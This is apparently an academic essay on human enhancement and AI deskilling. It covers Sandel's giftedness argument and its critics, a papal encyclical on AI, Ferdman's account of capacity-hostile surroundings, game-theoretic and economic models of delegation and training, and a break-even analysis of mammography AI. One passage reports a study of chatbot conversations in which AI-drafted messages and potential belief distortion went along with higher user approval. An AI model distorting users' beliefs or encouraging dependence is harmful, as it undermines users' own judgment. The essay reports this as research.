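Sandel argues that enhancement would weaken solidarity, because successful people share their wealth partly because they feel lucky. He compares this to health insurance, in which people pool their risks because nobody knows who will fall ill. If genetic tests could predict everyone's health, those with good prospects would leave the pool and costs would rise for the rest. In the same way, people who thought they had made their own talents might feel they owed nothing to less talented people.

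The argument about responsibility is the most convincing of the three, because it doesn't depend on a change in anyone's character. Once parents can prevent a trait, others can blame them for not doing so, even if the parents would rather have left it to chance. The argument about solidarity is weaker. In the insurance example, the damage comes from people knowing their risks, not from controlling them, and a government can prevent it by requiring everyone to join. Children whose parents bought their talents did nothing to earn them either, so they have as much reason as anyone to share what those talents bring.

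### Medicine, education and the wish for control

One objection is that medicine and education are also ways of mastering nature. Sandel replies that healing lets a child's natural capacities flourish and so honours nature instead of overriding it. He concedes more about education, agreeing that designing a child resembles the tutoring and constant management that some ambitious parents already impose, but he concludes that such parenting is also wrong. Following May, he says that parents need both accepting love, which affirms the child as they are, and transforming love, which seeks to improve them, and he thinks the two have fallen out of balance.

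This answer is consistent, but it makes enhancement a matter of degree. A parent who gave a child one safe memory drug and otherwise left the child alone might show more accepting love than a parent who hired five tutors. Healing is also hard to separate from enhancement in some of Sandel's own examples. American regulators approved growth hormone for healthy children whom doctors expected to be among the shortest 1% of adults. A boy with a hormone deficiency and a boy with short parents may be equally short, and it's hard to see why treating the first honours nature but treating the second doesn't.

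In *Mastery Without Mystery*, Kahane (2011) argues that Sandel confuses mastery with wilfulness. A wilful person recognises no standard except their own wishes. Parents who want their child to have a good life are trying to meet a standard they didn't invent, and they have to work within biological constraints. If they wanted to impose an arbitrary will, Kahane says, they would pick traits at random, much as happens in natural reproduction.

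Kahane also points out that people already control much of reproduction by choosing their partners and using contraception. He asks whether we should increase the role of chance, perhaps by choosing spouses by lottery or handing out contraceptives that sometimes fail. This is a form of the reversal test, in which opponents of a change consider whether they would welcome the opposite change. Nobody wants more chance in reproduction, so it can't be something to maximise. Sandel could still say that the current amount is about right, but he would have to explain why.

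Kahane thinks parents learn openness to the unbidden chiefly from a child's developing will, not from waiting to discover traits such as eye colour. This seems right, since a three-year-old will sometimes refuse to put on her shoes however good her genes are. It suggests that parents would still learn humility whatever genes they chose.

Kahane's last argument is that opposing enhancement is itself an attempt at mastery, because it tries to control technology and the future. But this would count against any rule. A town that bans building on its common is exercising control, but its people may simply want to leave the land alone.

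### Whether an attitude can justify a ban

The philosopher Frances Kamm objected that most people who want enhancement don't want mastery, and that even if they did, a bad motive doesn't make an action wrong. Someone who gives to charity to show off still helps the people who receive the money.

Hauskeller (2011), in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*, replies that Kamm has misread Sandel. In his reading, Sandel claims that enhancement is unwise rather than immoral, because people who lose their sense of giftedness will have poorer lives. The drive to mastery is a habit of a whole culture, and an action can express and strengthen it even if the person acting isn't seeking mastery. A mother who gives her son a study drug may only want him to pass his exams, but if every parent in the school does the same, they may all come to see children as things to improve.

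This makes Sandel's position more plausible, but it also makes it a weaker argument for a ban. People are usually free to live unwisely, and a government that banned a drug because of the attitude its use expressed would also have reason to ban private tutors. Kahane suggests trying to change shallow attitudes directly instead. A school could, for example, stop publishing rankings of its pupils.

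### Gifts without a giver

Many critics suspect that Sandel's argument is religious. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan objected that a gift requires a giver and that nature can't be one. Kass and the philosopher John Harris raised the further problem that much of what nature gives us is bad.

Hauskeller answers Kass and Harris by distinguishing gifts, such as a healthy body, from things that are merely given, such as diseases or a tendency to cancer. A gift is good for the person who receives it, or the giver at least means it to be. Nobody can demand or earn it, and whoever receives it should look after it and be grateful.

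Hauskeller replies to Caplan that people often feel grateful without having anyone to thank. They are glad that they can walk or that their children are healthy, and they know they did nothing to deserve it. He thinks this gratitude is more basic than gratitude to a particular person, and that it makes people generous. Blood donors, for example, often say they want to give something back, though they have received nothing from the strangers who will get the blood.

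Kahane thinks this is a mistake for anyone who doesn't believe in God. If God exists, someone intended everything that happens, and a believer who accepts misfortune is trusting in a good plan. If God doesn't exist, no one intends what we leave to chance, and we have no reason to be humble before it. Kahane also notes that Sandel ends his earlier paper by wondering whether we need a "re-enchantment of nature", which suggests he isn't sure his argument works without religion.

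Caplan's objection is the easier one to answer. Whether or not "gratitude" is the right word, people plainly have the feeling Hauskeller describes, and it may well make them kinder. The greater difficulty is that Hauskeller calls something a gift only if it is good. We therefore have to know which of our traits are good before we know which are gifts, so the idea of a gift can't tell us which traits to keep. Danaher notices that this risks begging the question. Buchanan's reply to Fukuyama applies here too.

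It also doesn't follow that people shouldn't improve a gift. Someone who inherits a garden can be grateful for it and still plant an apple tree. Hauskeller answers that people who always look for something better stop seeing what is good in what they have. He quotes Bostrom's picture of a future in which people enjoy music that is to Mozart as Mozart is to bad Muzak. He argues that if Mozart is good only until something better comes along, the same will be true of the new music, and nobody will ever have reason to be satisfied. But people can want better music and still think Mozart is very good. Many people who love Mozart think Bach might be better.

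Buchanan doubts that enhancement would ever leave people with too little to feel lucky about, since even radical enhancement would leave most of life outside our control. Hauskeller replies that the question is whether people would still be inclined to feel lucky. Researchers could test this psychological question, for instance by following families who select embryos and comparing how they and other families talk about luck and desert. Neither Sandel nor Hauskeller offers evidence of this kind.

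### From genes to AI

All of these arguments are about changing bodies and brains. AI can write a student's essays without altering the student's body or brain the way a drug or a genetic change does. If human nature consists of typical traits that come from our genes, as Fukuyama thought, then people who let AI do all their reasoning would keep their human nature. Their children would be born with the same power to reason, even if they never learned to use it. But these people would no longer exercise that power, and perfectionism explains why this might matter better than Fukuyama does.

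The President's Council's worry about how people improve applies more directly to AI. The council wrote that using a calculator doesn't make someone a knower of arithmetic, and asked whether a chip that loaded a physics textbook into the brain would make its owner a knower of physics. A student who copies a chatbot's answer is in much the same position. But a chatbot that asks questions and gives hints works through language, as teachers do, and the student can follow each step. By the council's standard, learning from such a chatbot is a more human way to improve than taking modafinil, even though only modafinil raises the student's own alertness.

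Habermas's argument mostly doesn't apply to AI, because nobody designs the people who use it. The nearest case is a child who grows up talking to a chatbot whose makers have decided what it should encourage. The child can argue with the chatbot but not with a gene, so the chatbot's influence is more like an upbringing. But children can resist only the influences they notice, and a parent's aims are usually easier to notice than a company's.

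Sandel's argument is about an attitude, so it could in principle apply to any technology. But people who hand their work to AI are hardly exercising hyperagency, because they are choosing less and have every reason to know that the result isn't wholly their own doing. If anything, a lawyer whose best arguments come from a chatbot ought to be humbler about them. Sandel's worry about growing responsibility applies better to AI. A client who loses a case may one day blame the lawyer for not using AI, just as a teammate might blame a player for taking the field without stimulants.

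Openness to the unbidden may also be at risk. Kahane says that other people's existence already gives us a sense of the limits of our mastery, though he thinks we fully appreciate what lies outside us only when we face an impersonal, purposeless universe. A friend gets bored, disagrees or has to go home, while a company can build an AI companion that does none of these things. Someone who spent most evenings with such a companion might find it harder to put up with people. This worry concerns one sort of design and has little to do with whether AI changes human nature.

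### *Magnifica Humanitas*

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a papal letter setting out Catholic teaching), which brings together human nature, limits and AI. It starts from the dignity of persons. In a passage quoted in *Humanitas* (2026), a review in Front Porch Republic by the Lutheran headmaster Joshua Pauling, Leo writes that people's value "does not depend on what they achieve or produce." He says they have dignity simply because they exist and because God willed, created and loves them.

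Leo then argues that people mature through their limits. Because they are weak and need one another, they learn compassion and generosity and form relationships. A culture that treats every limit as a defect will try to remove the conditions for this growth. He therefore rejects transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology, and says our duty in the age of AI is to "remain profoundly human". According to Orban (2026), in *Where the Pope is right about AI*, Leo insists that nothing must ever replace or surpass humanity. He thinks people become more than human through God's grace, not technology. He also says AI only imitates intelligence, and that no computer can create "a heart that gives itself".

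The claim about worth doesn't depend on the theology. Orban, a futurist who favours human enhancement and rights for AI, also refuses to measure people by their output, but he doesn't base this on God. Pauling sees a further advantage in valuing people for what they are, because that view doesn't have to change as machines improve. Pauling contrasts it with the mistake of looking for what is special about humans in whatever machines can't yet do, and calls this the "humanity of the gaps", a term borrowed from Patrick Anderson.

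But this claim gives no reason to resist deskilling. If people's worth doesn't depend on what they can do, someone who has lost the ability to write an argument is worth as much as before. So Leo's case against letting AI take over too much has to rest on what he says about limits.

Much of that can also hold without theology. Pauling's examples are caring for a toddler or an elderly parent and sitting for hours with someone who is grieving. These are slow and often exhausting, and many people who have done them, religious or not, say it made them more patient or loving. Limits can also make attention valuable. A person can be in only one place at a time, so a friend who spends the evening with you gives up doing something else, whereas a chatbot can talk to millions of people at once without giving up anything.

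The claim that nothing should ever surpass humanity is harder to separate from the theology. If God made human beings for a particular relationship with him, it may be wrong to try to replace them. A secular reader might fear that machines more capable than people could be dangerous, but would need a further reason to think it wrong in itself for anything to surpass us.

### Critics of the encyclical

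Pauling, who admires the encyclical, thinks Leo ties limits too closely to suffering. Leo writes that eliminating all suffering would eventually extinguish love and desire too. Pauling objects that Christians expect a heaven with love and no suffering, and that Adam and Eve were limited even before the Fall. A secular reader could point to two people who need each other's help to carry a piano. They are limited but needn't be suffering, and they may become friends through the work. If Pauling is right, doctors can fight pain and disease as hard as they like without threatening the limits that bring people together.

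Pauling's distinction also helps with a more general weakness in arguments from limits. Good can come of things we should still get rid of. People have learned courage and loyalty in wars, but that doesn't justify starting one. Leo needs to show that a particular limit does more good than harm and that there is no better way to get the same good. This is easier to show for having to wait for a friend's reply than for dementia.

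Orban says that human limits are contingent and not sacred, that we have them because of how we evolved, and that we may have mistaken them for laws of nature. That is true of many limits, but it doesn't show that they have no value. The many years that human children take to grow up are also contingent, and if children were independent at two, they and their parents would probably love each other differently.

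The theologian Ilia Delio, writing in the National Catholic Reporter in June 2026, objects to the word "remain". Delio thinks it presupposes that humans have a fixed essence to protect, whereas the Jesuit scientist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin saw humanity as still evolving, partly through its technology. Delio agrees with Leo that our limits make love possible, but would ask what people are becoming and whether it leads to greater love. That is a better question than whether something is new, and it makes love, rather than human nature, the standard for telling good changes from bad. Buchanan recommends much the same approach.

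Leo's own church sometimes treats human nature as unfinished. In a March 2026 text on transhumanism, the Vatican's theological commission (2026) describes personal identity as both "a gift and a task", and says that people shape who they are, starting from the body they have. On that view, the dispute with Delio is partly about how much of the task people may do with machines.

Others complain about what Leo left out. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) criticises him for not discussing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, although the Vatican had done so in *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025. From the opposite side, Engels's essay *Magnifica Humanitas*, subtitled "The Encyclical That Almost Said No", accuses the Church of backing away from the most important question. Transformer's complaint is fair, because Leo's claim about human worth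 is one of the few that would still hold if AI outdid people at everything, though it wouldn't settle how they should spend their time.

Orban and Leo agree most closely about people who don't want to keep up. Leo wants to protect those who can't or won't match the pace of the machines. Orban proposes a "right to non-adoption", by which he means that people should be able to refuse an aid and still live with dignity. They are already permitted to refuse, but someone who refuses an aid that every employer expects may be unable to earn a living, so the right depends on what everyone else does.

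## Effects on society that individual choice cannot avoid

When some people choose to use an aid, their choices sometimes also affect those who refuse it. Defenders of an aid often say that nobody has to use it, which is a good reply if the aid affects only the people who choose it.

A good web designer could lose work because of chatbots even if she has never used one. A letter that discussed the client's project in detail used to show that the worker had put effort into applying. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for jobs. Before language models arrived, employers there were willing to pay much more for workers who sent such letters, but afterwards they were not. Galdin and Silbert then simulated an extreme case in which letters reveal nothing about a worker's ability. Compared with the market before language models, employers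 in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

### Surroundings that discourage a capacity

The philosopher Avigail Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, argues that willpower alone cannot protect people from deskilling. Ferdman accepts that particular skills, such as basket-weaving, can disappear harmlessly. The worry is about core capacities, which Ferdman, a perfectionist, thinks people need to develop in order to live well. The will matters most because the others are hard to develop without it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

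1. To be skilled in a capacity is to control its exercise, which includes starting the activity oneself and adjusting it along the way.
2. People gain this control only through long practice, usually with others who show them how.
3. Those others also teach them that the capacity is worth having.
4. Some surroundings offer few occasions for practice, or tempt people to avoid it.
5. People who grow up in such surroundings learn the capacity only superficially, so they don't come to value it or pass it on.

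Therefore a society that wants its members to keep these capacities has to provide surroundings that encourage them.

The third and fifth steps go beyond the ordinary point that unused skills fade. A girl whose parents and teachers enjoy arguing about books will probably learn how to argue and why people bother. If the adults around her let a chatbot settle every question, she could still decide to practise alone, but she would have nobody to learn from and little reason to start. Ferdman says it is unrealistic to expect people to be "virtuous superheroes", a phrase from the philosopher Carl Mitcham.

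Ferdman calls surroundings "capacity-hostile" if they restrict the development and use of core capacities, and "capacity-conducive" if they encourage it. A public library is conducive because it encourages people to read. Ferdman thinks people learn to value a capacity more easily when they meet in person, and so wants community centres and good public spaces as well as better software.

### From making plans to following them

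Ferdman's main example is an AI personal assistant that someone might ask how to find a partner, choose a career or make up with a friend. The assistant proposes a plan, adapts it to the user's preferences and reminds them what to do next. People who make their own plans have to choose between options and coordinate their plans with other people's. Those who follow an assistant's plan mostly respond to prompts, which Ferdman considers more like a habit than a skill. They can also blame the assistant if the plan fails, and so learn less from the failure. A good mentor steps back once the learner can manage, but an assistant that is always available and keeps offering more help gives people little reason to stop asking.

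One of Ferdman's illustrations, the scheduling app Sunsama, is weaker than it looks. The app puts tasks into free slots, reminds users to take breaks and prompts them to write a journal entry in the evening. But it also prompts them each morning to choose their priorities and connect the day's tasks to their weekly goals, so a disorganised person might do more real planning with it than without it.

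Ferdman accepts that letting an assistant arrange one's day is harmless in itself, and that people can hand over planning if they use the same capacities elsewhere. The concern is assistants that take over many activities at once. The harm to people's ability to plan is still mostly a prediction, since nobody has followed users for years to see whether they become worse at running their own lives.

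The closest evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs or value judgments that weren't their own, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort users' beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were more frequent when people discussed relationships. Some users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic interest, and apparently sent them with few changes. A few later regretted messages that the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

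Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. This supports Ferdman's doubt that individual choice will correct the problem, although some people may want to defer to someone else. But Sharma and colleagues mainly measured what a conversation might lead to, and single conversations can't show a slow loss of ability. They also note that losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, doesn't necessarily leave people with less control over their lives.

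Ferdman also needs to say how much narrowing is too much. Ferdman treats a loss of opportunities as serious when it is systematic and lasting and discourages people from making up for it elsewhere, but these criteria don't set a threshold. A man who lets an assistant plan his meals, travel and working day may still get plenty of practice at planning by organising a choir of forty people, while his neighbour may use the assistant the same way and plan nothing else. To call the assistant capacity-hostile, a critic would have to know which case is more typical and how people spent their time before they had it.

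### Distrust, devaluation and discouragement

*Losing Our Voice?* (Robbins and Blundell, 2025) makes a similar argument about writing and art. It points out that people may be able to avoid using generative AI but can't avoid reading or looking at its output, because they often can't tell that AI made it. Robbins and Blundell expect this to harm human expression by making people distrust it, value it less and attempt it less often.

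Distrust is the most plausible of these effects. Someone who receives a love letter now has some reason to wonder who wrote it. Robbins and Blundell cite research by Hohenstein and colleagues, who found that AI-generated replies could make people seem warmer and more cooperative, but that people judged their partners more harshly if they suspected them of using AI. Honest writers can therefore come under suspicion because other people use AI, as students do when teachers wrongly accuse them of cheating. Distrust won't spread evenly, though. An old friend will probably recognise your jokes and a teacher can ask a student to explain an essay, but strangers who only exchange text have no such checks.

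Robbins and Blundell compare the fall in value to what happens when nobody can tell a fake luxury bag from a real one. The comparison seems right about prices, at least where buyers don't care who made the product. A company that needs a picture for a leaflet will pay an illustrator less if AI can make the picture for almost nothing.

Expression can also lose value as evidence about the person who produced it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a tool on Freelancer.com that wrote cover letters for some workers. After the tool arrived, the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. Employers turned instead to workers' past jobs on the site, which doesn't help talented newcomers who have none.

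It is less clear that expression loses its value to the people it is for. If you know your husband wrote you a poem, it doesn't become worthless because a machine could write a better one. This kind of devaluation therefore depends on people doubting who made the work. Robbins and Blundell admit that human expression might even gain value for a time, because its imperfections could show that a person made it, but they reply that AI can learn to imitate the imperfections too. That is a good reply about evidence in the work itself, but people have other evidence, such as having watched someone draw.

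Robbins and Blundell illustrate discouragement with the example of one author's partner, who writes her cheesy poems that she loves. He might stop if he thought everyone else was sending better poems written with AI. Robbins and Blundell also compare people who write unaided to a cyclist trying to win without drugs when all the other riders take them. But unlike the poet, the cyclist has to beat other people. People who will be ranked against AI users will clearly be discouraged, but the poet will be discouraged only if he wrongly thinks his poems are competing with other people's.

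Robbins and Blundell also cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that people did better on tasks with generative AI but were then less motivated and more bored when they did similar tasks without it. This is evidence that using AI discourages the user, but the argument about society depends on the claim that other people's use discourages those who refuse to use it, which this finding doesn't show.

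### A contest in which both sides lose

The cyclist's problem can arise without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Suppose Anna and Ben are competing for a scholarship that is worth 10 points to the winner and goes to the better essay. The rules allow AI. Writing an essay unaided teaches the writer something worth 3 points, and using AI teaches nothing. If only one of them uses AI, that person wins. If both use it or neither does, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 points. The table gives Anna's total first and Ben's second.

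| | Ben writes unaided | Ben uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna writes unaided** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **Anna uses AI** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Ben writes unaided, Anna gets 10 points with AI and 8 without it. If Ben uses AI, she gets 5 with it and 3 without it. She does better with AI whatever Ben does, and the same is true of him. So they both use it and get 5 points each, though each would have got 8 if neither had used it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Telling Anna that she doesn't have to use AI doesn't help her, because refusing alone would leave her with 3 points.

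The prize is worth *V*, and the learning a student loses by using AI is worth *L*. Using AI raises each student's expected prize by *V*/2, whatever the other does. The dilemma therefore arises only when *L* is more than zero but less than *V*/2, which is 5 points here. If the students valued the learning at 6 points, both would write unaided.

The example also assumes that there is only one prize, so one student's gain is the other's loss. If AI saved each student time worth 4 points, each would get 9 points when both used it, and neither would have reason to complain. Anna and Ben also choose separately and only once. Two friends who trusted each other could agree to write unaided, but two thousand applicants could not. The same table fits a study drug if the 3 points stand for harm to health instead of lost learning. A safe drug would cause no such loss, and both students might gain from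 understanding their subject better.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes a version without a fixed prize. In its model, AI helps at first because people get results with less effort. As more people delegate their work, errors spread and people get worse at spotting them. Quality eventually falls as a result, but each person still has reason to keep delegating.

### Why it may be hard to go back

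A group that regretted relying on AI might find it hard to stop. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who work either with AI or with their own skill, which grows with practice and fades when they use AI. They occasionally compare themselves with someone else and tend to copy people who are doing better.

If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a group of experts adopts AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone has lost the skill, a person who gives up AI has almost no skill at first and does badly for a while, so few people copy them. Under one set of assumptions about how fast people relearn, the group returns to unaided work only if AI-assisted work is worth less than 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, the group keeps working in whichever way everyone already does. A period of low prices could therefore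 lead people to rely on AI, and they might continue after prices rose again. The lower threshold depends on how quickly people relearn the skill, not on how quickly they lose it, which suggests that good retraining could do a lot to keep the choice open.

The model contains no data about real workers. It also assumes that AI is equally useful at every skill level and that people don't look ahead, though an employer who foresaw the problem could pay staff while they relearned. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) also finds that people can get locked in to AI, but in its model AI-assisted work may pay less as it becomes more alike, which discourages further use.

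### Enhancements that go out of date

Anna and Ben had the same aid. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, asks what would happen if biological enhancements kept improving as fast as phones and computers do. His argument needs three assumptions:

- Enhancements improve so quickly that each one looks out of date within about five years.
- People can't update the one they have.
- People still compete for jobs and status.

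The second assumption is true of changes to embryos, which parents can make only once. It may also be true of brain implants that work only if surgeons fit them while a child's brain is still developing. Other enhancements might cost too much to buy twice.

Under these conditions, people would be at their best compared with others for two or three years in their early twenties, instead of twenty or thirty years. After that, younger people with better enhancements would outcompete them for the rest of their lives. Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race". He expects people to work frantically during their short peak, then regret that they, or their parents, hadn't waited for a better version. Some could end up worse off than people with no enhancement. For example, someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet would be in serious trouble if the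 manufacturer went out of business.

Earlier writers warned that people who enhance themselves only to get ahead might cancel out one another's gains. Sparrow adds that people who want a better memory for its own sake would also fall behind. At any given time it would make sense for them to enhance themselves, yet they might reasonably prefer a world where nobody could.

Sparrow acknowledges that the argument fails if progress is slow, since older people already give way gradually to younger ones. He also considers Allen Buchanan's point that one person's enhancement can benefit others, since a cleverer generation might cure its parents' diseases. Sparrow replies that people with enhancements of different ages may find it hard to cooperate, and that feeling inferior could outweigh the material gains.

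In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, Savulescu replies that he would be furious if his parents could have given him 160 years of life instead of 80, but the law forbade it because children born ten years later would get 320. He thinks societies should try to reduce envy instead of denying people good things because others will later have better ones. This reply is convincing for health and long life, which are good for people whatever their neighbours have, but less convincing for a trait that people want mainly because it helps them beat others to a job.

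Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, argues that obsolescence comes with any fast-moving technology, and that AI is a much nearer threat than genetic enhancement. He thinks obsolescence is a threat mainly if society values people for what they produce. People could respond by giving more importance to relationships, play and personal fulfilment. That may be a better way to value people, but a thirty-year-old whom no employer wants would still need money for rent, so Danaher's hopeful future also requires some other way of sharing out income.

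Sparrow's second assumption mostly fails for AI, because anyone can switch to a newer chatbot. But a skill that someone has spent years learning can go out of date. A student who expects AI to overtake translators before she qualifies has good reason not to start training. If most students think the same way, few people will be left who can teach translation or judge it.

### Who trains the next experts

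In many trades, beginners work in exchange for training. Kellogg Insight (2026) quotes the economist Luis Rayo, who describes a bargain in which a master trains an apprentice, who then for a while earns less than the value of their work. A junior lawyer who spends long evenings checking documents makes a similar exchange. If AI can check the documents, the junior has less to offer in return for being taught.

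Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when the bargain survives by comparing the value of what a fully trained person produces with AI to the value of what AI produces alone. If the first is more than *e* (about 2.72) times the second, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, training shrinks and may collapse. Suppose a trained lawyer with AI produces work worth $300 an hour and AI alone produces work worth $100. The ratio is 3, so training is safe. If a better AI raises these figures to $330 and $150, the ratio falls to 2.2 and training is at risk, even though the lawyer is more productive.

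Training can also get worse even if the number of junior jobs doesn't fall. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) examines tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts can't fully put into words and that beginners pick up by working beside them. For example, a leading architect might need ten juniors for each project. If AI reduces this to five, the other five may find work with less able architects, learn less from them and later teach less well themselves. Output rises at first, but the best methods spread more slowly. If AI also saves the leading architect enough time to run three projects, she trains fifteen juniors instead of ten, and the best methods spread faster.

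Ide thinks the early evidence on junior jobs fits the first outcome better, but there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go or whom they learn from. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, sees a similar danger in software. He says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM) that AI lets senior engineers work faster but can harm younger engineers, who benefit from working with senior ones.

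The loss would eventually affect standards as well as output. Only people with experience of a practice can judge its internal goods well. If a newspaper's juniors never write a story, in twenty years its editors may be unable to tell a well-reported story from a merely fluent one. Ferdman's point about shared valuing also applies, since these editors may not see why the difference matters.

People also learn from what strangers write down. A programmer who solves a difficult problem and posts the answer online helps everyone who meets it later. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) argues that AI can weaken this process even while it gives each person good advice. People who get an answer from AI make less effort to find one themselves, so they add less to the shared knowledge that both people and AI rely on. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence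 that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to AI. This doesn't yet prove that knowledge was lost, since many of the missing questions may already have been answered.

In the worst outcome of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, shared general knowledge disappears, but only if AI advice is accurate enough and people cut their own effort sharply in response. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that curiosity, professional norms or institutional rules may keep people working at hard problems. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better ways of pooling what people discover make a collapse less likely. If AI produces some new knowledge itself, shared knowledge shrinks without vanishing. The argument would no longer hold if AI could fully replace human discovery.

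Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and says that including them would change its main results. In real life, older people are still around to teach what they know. The omission is important, but older experts can pass on tacit knowledge only if younger people work with them, and Ide fears AI will reduce that contact.

### New ways to learn a trade

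Defenders of AI can reply that societies have replaced apprenticeships before. In the early nineteenth century most American lawyers trained in a practising lawyer's office, and law schools later took over much of this training. So if document checking no longer pays for a junior's training, something else may pay for it.

Medicine suggests what that would take. Medical schools took over the part of training that could be taught through lectures and books, but new doctors still spend years treating patients under supervision, which public money helps to pay for in the United States. Other trades could do the same, but someone would have to pay a cost that juniors used to cover with their own work. A single law firm has little reason to pay it, because the lawyers it trains can leave for a rival that trained nobody. This puts the firms in much the same position as Anna and Ben.

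Aids can also let people take up a practice they would otherwise have stayed out of. With dictation software, people who can't use a keyboard can write. A teenager who wants to learn programming but knows no programmers can now ask a chatbot to explain a mistake. Ferdman may be right that a human mentor would be better, but this teenager doesn't have one. If many people in this position took up programming, the trade might gain more future experts than it lost through the decline in junior jobs. To become experts, they would still have to solve some hard problems by themselves, and most would at some point need to work with better programmers.

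## When erosion justifies restriction

A critic who has shown that an aid erodes something valuable must still argue that the gains from the aid don't outweigh the loss, and that a restriction would prevent the loss legitimately and without unacceptable downsides. Comparing the gains with the loss is partly arithmetic.

### A break-even rule

Suppose that an aid adds *g* points to someone's performance when it is available, compared with what they could do before they had it. Because they get out of practice, they do *d* points worse than before when it isn't available. If they have the aid for a share *a* of their work, they gain *a* × *g* points on average and lose (1 − *a*) × *d*. The aid pays when

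*a* > *d* / (*g* + *d*).

If, for illustration, an aid adds 10 points when it is available (*g*) and the loss of skill takes away 6 when it is not (*d*), the person benefits overall as long as the aid is available more than 6/16, or 37.5%, of the time. Most software works far more often than that. At 95% availability, the person gains an average of 9.5 points and loses 0.3, and *d* would have to be more than 19 times *g* for the aid to do net harm. A study drug doesn't reduce practice, so *d* is close to zero unless the user becomes dependent on it. Without dependence, a drug that helps at all is a net benefit, however rarely people can get it.

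The rule gives every piece of work equal weight, but a pilot may lose the autopilot in exactly the conditions in which a mistake kills everyone on board. If mistakes matter twenty times as much when the aid is missing, the 6 points count as 120 and the threshold rises to 92%. The rule also leaves out any value the skill has in itself. Someone who thinks losing the skill is as bad as losing *v* points all the time should use a threshold of (*d* + *v*)/(*g* + *d*). This is 50% if *v* is 2 and 100% if *v* is 10, in which case the aid never gives a net benefit. Perfectionists and their critics disagree about *v*, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

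People can also use an aid and keep practising without it. If regular practice preserves the skill, it is better than a ban unless it reduces output by more than the 9.5 points a ban would give up. The third premise is therefore hard to defend for an outright ban, even when the loss of skill is real.

### A measured gain and an unmeasured loss

Doctors have a good estimate of *g* for one kind of AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, software was used to decide whether a mammogram needed one reader or two, and to help them find suspicious areas. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without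 it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Fewer cancers were found between screenings in the AI group (1.55 per thousand women against 1.76), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), so they got less practice. The trial compared two ways of screening rather than the same radiologists before and after they had AI, so it gives no value for *d*. But *d* could be at most 73.8, which would mean the radiologists had lost all ability to find cancer unaided. With *g* at 6.7, the AI would still be a net benefit in that case if it worked more than 92% of the time.

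That calculation is too kind to the AI, because the 80.5% came from software and skilled radiologists working together. Radiologists who had lost all their skill couldn't tell which of the software's suspicions were right. When people supervise a tool, the gain depends partly on the skill that the tool may erode. If fading skill lowered detection with AI by 6.7 percentage points, the advantage would be gone even if the software never failed. (Taken at face value, the Polish colonoscopy study found no gain over the doctors' old detection rate, so *g* wasn't positive at all.)

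Still, a ban on AI in breast screening would be hard to defend on present evidence. It would cause screening to miss about seven more of every hundred cancers, to prevent a loss of skill that nobody has measured. A clinic could instead have its radiologists read old mammograms without AI every few months, where a mistake can't hurt a patient, and give more practice to anyone whose results are getting worse. Screening can also usually wait a day if the software fails, while surgery often can't.

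Sometimes a backup skill stops mattering because the technology improves. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix a problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. A hospital that had held back keyhole surgery to protect the older skill would have made patients worse off. But some complications may still require open surgery, and Chehade could say this only in hindsight. At the same event, Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which skills doctors need to retain and observed that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI isn't there.

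### Whether the present level is best

When the figures are this uncertain, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue in *The Reversal Test* that it often falls on the opponents of enhancement. They start from evidence that people prefer what they already have. In one study, Californian electricity customers chose between combinations of price and reliability. Of those with a very reliable supply, 60% wanted to keep it and under 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of the customers with the less reliable service, 58% wanted to keep it and under 6% wanted to switch to the more reliable one.

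Bostrom and Ord suspect that the same bias makes people oppose raising human intelligence. They propose a test: anyone who thinks that increasing some capacity would be bad, and that reducing it would be bad too, should explain why the present level is best. Only a few possible levels can be better than the levels on either side, so it would be a coincidence if ours were one of them. Someone who can't explain this is probably biased towards the status quo.

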